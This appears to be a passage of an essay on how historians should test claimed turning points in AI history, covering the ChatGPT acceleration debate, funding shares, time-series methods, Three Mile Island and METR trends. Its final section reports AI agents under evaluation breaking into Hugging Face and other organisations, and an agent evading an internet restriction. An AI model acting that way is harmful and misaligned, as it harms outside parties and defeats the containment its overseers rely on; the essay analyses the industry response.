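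Collins takes bottleneck theories more seriously than other turning-point claims. In a bottleneck theory, the historian explains why a long development could continue only under a narrow set of circumstances. Jack Goldstone, for example, argued that the industrial revolution depended on political conditions in England that a change of wind in 1688 could have prevented. Collins doubts that England was the only possible route, but he can examine each link in the argument. Habryka made a similar claim about RLHF, which he thought had removed the main obstacle to selling language models to the public.

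### Ten billion dollars, or two weeks

In January 2023 Christiano published a defence of his research on RLHF. Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value.

Christiano thought this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had such an effect because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

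They came closer once Habryka explained what he was counting. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally. He guessed that investment could vary by half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well products did. By these estimates, all products together accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8 to 20 per cent of that amount, and 2 to 5 per cent of total investment.

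Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and was probably happy to accept 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. His estimate of one to four weeks covered the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT.

He gave no formula, but a simple model produces similar numbers. Suppose that advanced AI arrives when yearly investment reaches a certain level, and that investment multiplies by G every year. If an event permanently raises investment by a fraction f, AI arrives earlier by:

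weeks gained = 52 × ln(1 + f) / ln G

The faster investment is already growing, the less an extra few per cent matters, because spending would soon have reached the higher level anyway.

| Growth of investment | 2% more investment | 5% more investment | 20% more investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 3.9 weeks | 9.7 weeks | 36 weeks |
| Doubles every year | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks | 14 weeks |
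| Triples every year | 0.9 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 9 weeks |

Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks is consistent with industry spending that roughly triples each year. The last column shows the result if Habryka's total was too high. Another commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in 2023, which would make $10 billion a 20 per cent increase. Christiano and Habryka could therefore agree on the $10 billion and still reach results that differ by a factor of ten, if they counted different spending as relevant.

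The effect is smaller if the $10 billion is added only once. If the timing of advanced AI depends instead on the total amount that companies have ever spent, an extra $10 billion brings it forward by the time the industry would take to spend $10 billion at its rate of spending when advanced AI arrives. At $300 billion a year, roughly what four American companies planned to spend in 2025, that is about 12 days.

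Habryka thought that much of the money invested after ChatGPT would go directly towards human-level AI, and that this made it three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka reached his own estimate of 8 to 16 weeks by adding a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race. Such a chance can make up most of the average. For example, a 5 per cent chance of a two-year acceleration adds about five weeks, but nobody has good evidence for the 5 per cent figure.

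The release dates offer a rough check. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT moved that excitement forward by 15 weeks. Whether it moved advanced AI forward by as much depends on how investors behave. If they respond mainly to what AI can visibly do, GPT-4 would have brought them in anyway, and ChatGPT's early start would soon have stopped mattering. If a boom instead takes a certain amount of time to develop once it begins, everything after the launch came up to 15 weeks sooner. Habryka's higher figures can be right only if the boom worked mostly in the second way, or if its early growth caused further growth.

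Christiano also complained that Habryka's method would assign far more influence in total than there actually was. Google's decisions, better chips, GPT-3 and many other things also affected investment, and the method could credit each of them with billions. Later in the exchange, he partly defended Habryka on this point. Suppose that 100 independent events each push a year's investment up or down by $10 billion. Many of them cancel out, so the typical change in the total is $10 billion times the square root of 100, or $100 billion. The sizes of the separate effects, ignoring direction, still add up to $1 trillion without any double counting.

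### What later evidence adds

Some of Christiano's doubts look weaker in hindsight. He thought it unlikely that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's value by $10 billion. In early 2024, a share sale valued the company at more than $80 billion, nearly three times its value a year before. But this rise reflects GPT-4 and everything else OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Much of it would probably have followed a launch in March 2023 too, so although it shows that the product was extremely valuable, it doesn't show that the release date was valuable.

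If Christiano's argument about overhangs is right, early investment in language models also slowed later progress, which would make the net effect of ChatGPT smaller than the table suggests. *What just happened* disputes this argument with figures from 2025. AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of that year, and five technology companies were investing more than the world spent on oil and gas production. With that much money available, the supply of hardware could grow much more than Christiano assumed. The same figures weaken Habryka's case in another way, because $10 billion is a smaller share of a larger total.

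The dispute is also about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's impact. Christiano had worked on RLHF, so the $10 billion counts against his research only if ChatGPT needed RLHF. Habryka gave RLHF at least half of the credit for ChatGPT's impact. Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on good examples and another trained further with RLHF, which showed a real but modest improvement. He thought that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and that training it on good sample conversations would have had almost the same effect.

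In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. Habryka saw this as a test of the next best method after RLHF, and concluded that a chatbot trained without it was not a viable product. *What just happened* also cites the Bing case. But Habryka relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. Bing also searched the web, where users planted text to provoke it, so RLHF was not the only difference between the two chatbots.

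*What just happened* also cites a 2022 OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger. Ngo assumes the larger model had been trained on good examples, which would make this strong evidence against Christiano's view. But according to the abstract of OpenAI's paper, the larger model was ordinary GPT-3, which had no such training. The small model had been trained on examples before RLHF, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two methods. Beth Barnes, another researcher, told Ngo that the small model had probably also learned the tastes of the particular people who judged it. RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better, but this evidence does not show that a version without it would have failed.

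Habryka then had to show that nobody else would have developed RLHF in time. He argued that 18 months had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that only Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had built its own RLHF system. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which helps his argument. But he overlooked Sparrow, an RLHF chatbot that DeepMind described in a paper two months before ChatGPT's launch. A competitor therefore already had the method by 2022, though DeepMind might not have found it without OpenAI's safety researchers, because Sparrow's lead researcher, Irving, had come from OpenAI.

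Christiano's best candidate for a replacement was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that the work would speed up commercial AI. An equivalent project at a company with no ties to this group would be much better evidence that the work was replaceable, but Christiano did not name one. Still, language models were improving and companies had a strong motive to make them usable, so a delay of months, or perhaps a year or two, is more plausible than nobody solving the problem.

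The same reasoning must also apply to the benefits of RLHF. Christiano argued that starting early let researchers move on to better safety methods sooner. But if other people would soon have developed RLHF, they would soon have provided its benefits too. One reader of *What just happened* called the habit of discounting only the harm "a kind of accounting fraud". Christiano himself admitted that the more advanced methods had needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

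### The $30 million grant

The size of a contribution can be just as uncertain when everyone agrees on the amount. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI looks small beside the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers pledged and large beside the $133 million that donors reportedly gave. The second total is probably about right. OpenAI has said that its non-profit received around $130.5 million in donations. On either figure, the grant was about 23 per cent of the money, so Ngo's "over 20 per cent" is correct. Several other comparisons are also possible:

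| Comparison | Grant as a share |
|---|---|
| Money pledged to OpenAI in 2015 ($1 billion) | 3% |
| Money that donors reportedly gave ($133 million) | 23% |
| Donations from everyone except Musk (about $90 million) | 33% |
| All donations plus Microsoft's 2019 investment (about $1.13 billion) | 2.7% |
| Open Philanthropy's 2017 funding for OpenAI, university groups and MIRI (about $44 million) | 69% |

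Which row to use depends on the question. The $133 million is the right total for working out who paid for OpenAI as a charity. An account of who paid for GPT-3 should also include Microsoft, whose money arrived in 2019 and made the grant a small share of the total again. The last row is the most useful for Ngo's argument that Open Philanthropy shaped what people mean by "alignment", because it shows how one funder divided its support among competing approaches.

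These percentages don't estimate what would have happened without the grant, which depends on what other people would have done. Musk had promised in 2015 to cover whatever other donors did not, so in 2017 the grant may only have saved him money. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and after that the money would have been harder to replace. Open Philanthropy paid about $10 million a year, and OpenAI's whole budget for 2017 was around $30 million. Without the grant, OpenAI might have hired fewer researchers. It might also have turned to commercial investors sooner, which most critics of the grant would oppose.

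The grant's other effects, such as Karnofsky's seat on the board, are harder to compare with a total. Ngo argues that association with respected people also made OpenAI look like an authority on alignment, which made it harder for the field to reject the company's idea of safety. If he is right, a much smaller grant might have done almost as much harm. Evidence for this would have to come from recruits or other funders who trusted OpenAI because Open Philanthropy did.

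Changing the denominator also affects how fairly we can judge the decision. Open Philanthropy could not have calculated the 23 per cent in 2017, because nobody knew how much of the pledge would eventually arrive, but it could have asked how much had arrived by then.

### Replaceability and responsibility

Replaceability is the claim that if one person had not done something, another soon would have. Overdetermination differs in that several causes are present at once, and each would have been enough on its own. In the standard example, two fires meet and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Someone who tests for causes by removing one at a time would therefore conclude that neither fire mattered.

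The same problem arises with companies. If three AI companies each have an independent 70 per cent chance of building a dangerous system by a certain year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97.3 per cent. If one company gives up, the chance falls by 6.3 percentage points to 91 per cent, so each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. These three contributions add up to about 19 points, but removing all three companies would lower the chance by 97.3 points, to zero.

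*What just happened* describes a similar case, in which the people most likely to release a chatbot if OpenAI's team had not were also researchers who said they cared about alignment. Ngo thinks each group was excusing itself by pointing to the others, and he calls this a "colossal coordination failure". A historian's answer therefore depends on the size of the group considered. Removing one researcher might have changed almost nothing, but a great deal might have changed if none of them had believed that someone else would do it.

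Ngo also thinks that people should make decisions as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves. This is partly a causal claim, because colleagues copy each other and one person's refusal can encourage more. If, in the example, one company's withdrawal also reduced a second company's chance from 70 to 40 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 82 per cent. The first company's decision would then lower the overall chance by about 15 percentage points instead of 6.

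Ngo also thinks people are morally responsible for joining in, even if their absence would have changed nothing. The law often takes a similar view of the two fires. Replaceability is a good answer to the claim that a particular person changed history, but it does not excuse that person for joining in. A person can also make an enormous difference by accident and deserve no blame.

Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, pressed Ngo on causation in the comments on *What just happened*. Marks accepted that alignment work had made AI more commercially valuable, which he thought was practically unavoidable, but he wanted Ngo to count the benefits too. He argued that present systems could do much more damage than they do, and that many write out reasoning that people can read and monitor. Marks has an obvious interest in the answer, but his request is reasonable. Ngo replied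 that meeting it would require evaluating counterfactuals, which he did not think anyone could do reliably.

That reply is consistent with his refusal to say whether faster AI progress has been bad for the world, but it also limits what he can claim about the past. To say that alignment researchers were among the biggest forces behind capabilities, he too has to know roughly what would have happened without them. If nobody can estimate the benefits of their work, it is hard to see why it should be much easier to estimate how much they accelerated progress. His criticism of their reasoning and honesty is less affected by this problem, because it concerns what people did and said.

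### Changing when something happens, or what happens

Many of these disputes are about when something would otherwise have happened. The railways Fogel studied made a good deal of money for their owners, but he estimated that without them the United States would have reached the same income per person only about three months later. Similarly, the $10 billion and the two weeks are compatible, because ChatGPT could have redirected huge sums and still have brought advanced AI forward by less than a month.

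A change of date can still matter if it shifts two events by different amounts. ChatGPT drew governments' attention to AI as well as investors' money. Suppose GPT-4 would have caused the same alarm 15 weeks later. Christiano estimates that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, so governments would have gained 11 to 14 weeks to prepare. Habryka estimates 8 to 16 weeks, so they would have gained up to seven weeks or lost up to one. The release could therefore have sped up AI and still given people more time to respond to it, though the extra time would help only if they used it.

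Other effects change what happens rather than when, so they can't be measured in weeks. Habryka's greatest worry, besides the faster timetable, was that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race. He thought that Microsoft and Google were less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and that their power would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors. If either of them is right, ChatGPT's release mattered most for how it changed the number and behaviour of the companies in the race, and a delay until March 2023 would have mattered only if it had kept some companies out.

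## Data from before and after an event

Christiano and Habryka had to guess how AI investment would have grown without ChatGPT. If somebody measured the outcome regularly for years before an event, a historian can start from those measurements. In the usual method, called an interrupted time series, the historian fits a line to them, extends it past the event, and compares it with what happened. The extended line represents the world without the event, so the result still depends on a counterfactual, but others can check how the historian arrived at it.

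Suppose a field published 100, 120, 140 and 160 papers in the four years before a famous book, and 200, 220 and 240 in the three years after. Output was already growing by 20 papers a year before the book. If that trend had continued, the field would have published 180, 200 and 220 papers in the later years, so only 20 extra papers a year could be due to the book. Comparing the yearly averages before and after, 130 and 220, would credit the book with 90 a year because it ignores the earlier growth.

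Statisticians usually write the model like this:

outcome = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the event

Here "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and "time since the event" is 0 until the event. The earlier trend is b, any sudden jump is c, and any change in the trend is d. In the example, b and c are both 20 and d is 0. A jump that fades within a year or two would not count as a turning point, because a turning point must lead to a stable new course.

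Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They analysed 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies, and found about 11 per cent fewer after the ban than the earlier trend implied. The ban suits the method because it started on a single day and its effect on the heart should be quick. They think lung cancer would have been a worse outcome to study, because the delay is long and varies from person to person. Many proposed turning points in AI safety also have long and variable delays. For example, someone who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 might have joined the field in 2016 or in 2021.

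The comparison also can't separate the effect of an event from the effects of anything else that happened at about the same time. Italian hospitals had been adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed how many cases doctors recorded. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a comparison group that the event did not affect, or by comparing places that it reached at different times. This is hard for ChatGPT, because people in most rich countries could use it on the day it came out.

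### Choosing the date after seeing the data

A standard test for a change at a given date assumes that the date was chosen without looking at the data. If researchers choose the date because they saw a graph bend there, the result will look stronger than it should. Hansen (1992) gives the example of testing for a change in growth at the 1974 oil shock, a date that economists associate with slower growth because they had already seen growth slow after it. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992) make the same criticism in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*.

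Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of finding a change where there was none. Someone who runs ten independent tests then has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Tests of nearby dates in the same series are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

One remedy is to test every possible date, take the strongest result, and judge it against a stricter threshold that accounts for the search. Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, used this approach to recheck work by the economist Pierre Perron. Perron had assumed breaks at the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973, and concluded that, apart from those breaks, most of the American economic series he studied return to a steady trend after a disturbance. When Zivot and Andrews let the data determine the date, the evidence for his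 conclusion weakened for many of the series but strengthened for several others. Banerjee and colleagues studied seven rich countries in a similar way and found a slowdown in the early 1970s in three of them. A date picked with hindsight can therefore still pass the stricter test.

The usual candidates for turning points in AI safety come from people who know what happened next. A historian testing one should state, before looking at the numbers, which data series should change, in which direction and how soon. Lopez Bernal and colleagues give similar advice, because researchers who choose the form of the effect after seeing the data are more likely to mistake chance variation for an effect.

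### Three Mile Island and the reactors nobody ordered

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* calls the accident "the turning point", and many people believe it ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States. The accident is a good test of the method because the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives yearly figures.

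| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Orders for US nuclear reactors fell by 95 per cent between 1973 and 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Of the 124 reactor cancellations up to 2003, 53 (43 per cent) came before 1979. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) gives a similar share, 40 per cent, for 1960 to 2010.

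The projection depends heavily on where the fitted line starts. A straight line through the orders from 1965 to 1978 implies that utilities would have ordered about 47 reactors between 1979 and 1983. A line through the orders from 1975 to 1978 implies only five. Utilities ordered none, so the accident might seem to have prevented about 47 orders or five.

The smaller number is more believable. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against using old data when the trend has since changed substantially. But someone who starts in 1975 because orders collapsed that year has also chosen a date after seeing the data, so the choice needs evidence from outside the series. An official report on 1974, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, provides some. Utilities announced that year that they were deferring about half of all nuclear projects, and the report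 attributed the deferrals to worsening finances and lower forecasts of energy demand. Four years of data are too few for a precise estimate, but utilities were ordering so few reactors by 1978 that the accident could not have reduced orders by much.

The Three Mile Island accident could still have prevented a recovery. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey considers this possibility in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a post written with Nate Hultman, and lists several other obstacles. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to about 3 per cent. Utilities usually aimed to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand required, but they had 35 per cent more in 1975 and still had at least 30 per cent more in 1984. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, and interest rates reached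 about 20 per cent around 1980. Costs also rose and projects ran late in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. That comparison is helpful but imperfect, since regulators and voters in those countries also knew about Three Mile Island.

Construction permits look much more like a turning point. Regulators issued 13 in 1978, two in 1979 and none afterwards. Utilities had almost stopped placing orders, so permits would have run out eventually, but the government's totals imply that at least 31 reactors on order still had no permit at the end of 1978. The accident may have helped to stop some of those. Cancellations also rose, from 37 in the four years before 1979 to 48 in the four years from 1979. High interest rates coincided with the new safety rules, so the national figures cannot show which did more damage.

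Other outcomes changed briefly or not at all. Regulators issued four full-power operating licences in 1978, none in 1979 and four in 1981. The number of reactors licensed to operate rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had already started.

The best case for calling the accident a turning point is its effect on regulation. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the accident changed the focus of federal rules between 1979 and 1985 and led to stricter safety standards. Koomey agrees that it changed the rules and raised costs for some plants already under construction. The Nation's claim also concerns government and public scrutiny rather than orders. So the accident could have been a turning point for safety regulation even though most of the fall in orders came before it.

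### Three doubling times from one table

The starting date matters just as much for measurements of AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR published new estimates using more tasks (METR, 2026).

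The table gives METR's doubling times for three starting dates. The last column shows the task length that each doubling time predicts for Claude Opus 4.5. The predictions start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released nine months earlier, in February 2025, and could complete tasks of about 60 minutes.

| First year included | Doubling time (days) | Growth in a year | Projection for Claude Opus 4.5 (minutes) |
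|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 3.6 times | 157 |
| 2023 | 131 | 6.9 times | 255 |
| 2024 | 89 | 17 times | 508 |

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. The slowest trend falls just below this range and the other two fall inside it. METR used Opus 4.5 to calculate the trends, so this is not an independent test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have been unusually good or bad for its date. Still, the later models improved faster than the long-run trend.

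These doubling times don't show when or why the improvement sped up. If progress accelerated at any time after 2019, leaving out early years will usually make the trend steeper. Someone could cite the difference between the first two rows as evidence that ChatGPT caused the acceleration, or the third row as evidence that the late-2024 models that reason step by step did. The periods overlap, so the 2024 models affect all three doubling times.

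A proper test of whether ChatGPT's release changed how fast AI improved would fit a trend to the models released before it. METR's long trend includes only three of these, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and it uses their old scores because METR did not retest them on the new tasks. Three points are far too few to show how fast AI would have improved without ChatGPT.

Changes in measurement also affected the result. The doubling time from 2023 was 165 days with the old set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made progress between them look faster. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take at least eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. In March METR corrected its model and lowered some recent results by up to 20 per cent.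 METR considers the new tasks an improvement, and it may be right, but historians should not treat the difference between the two doubling times as evidence that AI progress sped up.

### What moved around ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

Polling on public opinion provides one of the clearer before-and-after comparisons for AI safety. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37 per cent in November 2021, 38 per cent in December 2022 and 52 per cent in August 2023. It was still 51 per cent in August 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025, so the increase lasted at least 22 months.

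Pew ran the December 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Concern had hardly changed by then, but many people had probably not yet heard of the chatbot. The increase came over the next eight months, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety published their letters. Pew's results are good evidence that something in that period changed American opinion, but they can't separate the effects of these events. Monthly surveys might have helped. The question also covers AI in daily life, so a person worried about losing a job would count the same as one worried about extinction.

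Research on AI safety was growing quickly before ChatGPT. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the number of papers on the subject had risen by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, or about 33 per cent a year. If that rate had continued, the number would have more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. A historian crediting ChatGPT with later growth should therefore look for an increase well beyond this. The count also depends on how the project classifies papers, and its definition of safety includes topics such as robustness and bias.

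The number of people in the field is harder to analyse. Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong that there were about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number working on policy and other non-technical subjects grew from about 100 to 500, while the number of technical researchers only doubled, from 300 to 600. This fits the idea that ChatGPT and the letters mattered more for politics than for research. But two estimates cannot show when the growth happened, or whether it began before these events. McAleese may also have found organisations in 2025 that he would have missed in 2022.

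Funding data are even worse for testing ChatGPT's effect. The FTX Future Fund, a large new charitable donor, collapsed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it failed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. A fall in donations during 2023 could conceal interest that ChatGPT had created, while a recovery might mean only that other donors were replacing FTX. Donations had also followed cryptocurrency prices before. According to Timelines Wiki, Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, gave far more in 2021, mostly because the price of Ethereum had risen and he had made a pledge in 2020.

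Counting the entries in Timelines Wiki for each year would not solve the problem, because the count would partly depend on how much time the editors had. They try to include every launch of an AI safety organisation, but they became more selective about publications after 2000 and may not yet have added recent grants.

Lawmaking also increased. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted one American state law on AI in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. If the count had kept growing at its average rate from 2016 to 2023, it would have reached about 85 in 2024, so the increase was well above that rough trend. But many of the laws covered subjects such as faked images, which also became more common and more convincing over the same period. The count is therefore better evidence that politicians had noticed AI than that they had accepted the arguments in the letters.

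Government safety institutes did not exist before 2023, so there is no earlier trend to project. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, report that Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and that seven jurisdictions had such an institute or something similar by the following autumn. The summit at Bletchley Park probably helped the idea spread, but the British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had already announced in April with an initial £100 million. The pause letter had appeared only a month before that announcement, probably too late to have been the main cause.

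Whether the institutes lasted depends on what counts as the same institution. Britain and the United States kept theirs but dropped "safety" from the names in 2025, calling them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute was still testing unreleased models for dangerous behaviour in 2026. Its budget and access to models would be better measures than the number of countries with an institute of whether the change of 2023 has lasted.

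### Was the breach of Hugging Face a turning point?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, and within three months leading AI companies had paused some of their work and promised outside checks. People may reasonably suspect that the breach caused these decisions, but a historian has to rely on dates and stated reasons because there is no regular series of earlier decisions to project forward.

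AI companies had shown caution before. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic held back Claude in 2022. But Anthropic had recently moved in the other direction. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company's new Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, dropped a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. If the companies became more careful that summer, they were not simply continuing a steady trend.

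OpenAI first responded soon after the breach. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in part of the company's training of models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The breach is a likely cause, but OpenAI might have delayed some of the training even without it. On 7 August the company had said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was skilled enough at hacking to reach the highest danger level in its safety rules. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

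On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. A month later, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. The breach of Hugging Face may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems, but the incidents it found were sufficient reason to take these measures.

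In late September, OpenAI announced a pause that covered more of its work than the August one. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. On either account, the breach of Hugging Face was not the immediate cause, but it may have made OpenAI quicker to stop. Contacting a chatbot is much less serious than attacking another company, yet the September pause was broader. Internal messages comparing the two incidents would be good evidence for this explanation.

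Other responses are harder to connect with the breach. On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let in evaluators. But Amodei also wrote that AI systems were starting to help improve themselves across the industry, which would worry him even if no agent had ever attacked Hugging Face. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

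Axios reported that a Federal Trade Commission investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Someone who dated the investigation from 30 September, when an official confirmed it to Reuters, could easily mistake it for another response to the breach.

### Brief attention or lasting change?

Political scientists have studied why some disasters change policy while others only attract attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that a policy is most likely to change when people recognise a problem, a solution is ready, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. A crisis can open such a "policy window", but the window usually closes soon. He thought that a crisis seldom has this effect by itself, and that it matters more if it confirms an existing worry or if similar events follow.

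The breach of Hugging Face had both advantages. AI safety researchers had warned for years about systems that escape their developers' control, and other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public within weeks. But the earlier warnings and later incidents also contributed to the response, which makes it harder to call the breach itself a turning point. A historian might do better to treat the whole series of incidents as the event.

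Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at nearly the same time. He found that earthquakes led to more serious policy discussion than hurricanes did, partly because the scientists and engineers who studied earthquakes were organised and had proposals ready. AI safety in 2026 was more like the earthquake case, because researchers had been proposing outside evaluations for years and companies and politicians could draw on those proposals.

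Organised groups can also use a disaster to promote a solution they already favoured, even one that would not have prevented it. Better isolation of systems under test might have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but more outside auditing might not have. Rules that address the actual failure would be stronger evidence that companies learned from this breach than a general promise of caution.

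After Three Mile Island, the pause in operating licences ended within about a year, but the new safety standards continued to affect how companies built and ran reactors. The closest equivalent in AI to the pause in licences is a pause in training. OpenAI has said it will resume training when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, so the resumption will not by itself show that the breach had no lasting effect. A better test would be whether OpenAI kept the safeguards once they began to delay a valuable product or a competitor without them took the lead.

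By early October 2026, less than three months had passed since the breach and only a few days since the accord. Future historians can check whether the auditors gained access, whether they published anything a company disliked, and whether Congress made any of the promises binding. They should also compare how fast the companies' security spending grew after the breach with how fast it grew before July. If spending was already rising quickly as models became better at hacking, the breach might have sped up the response by only a few months.
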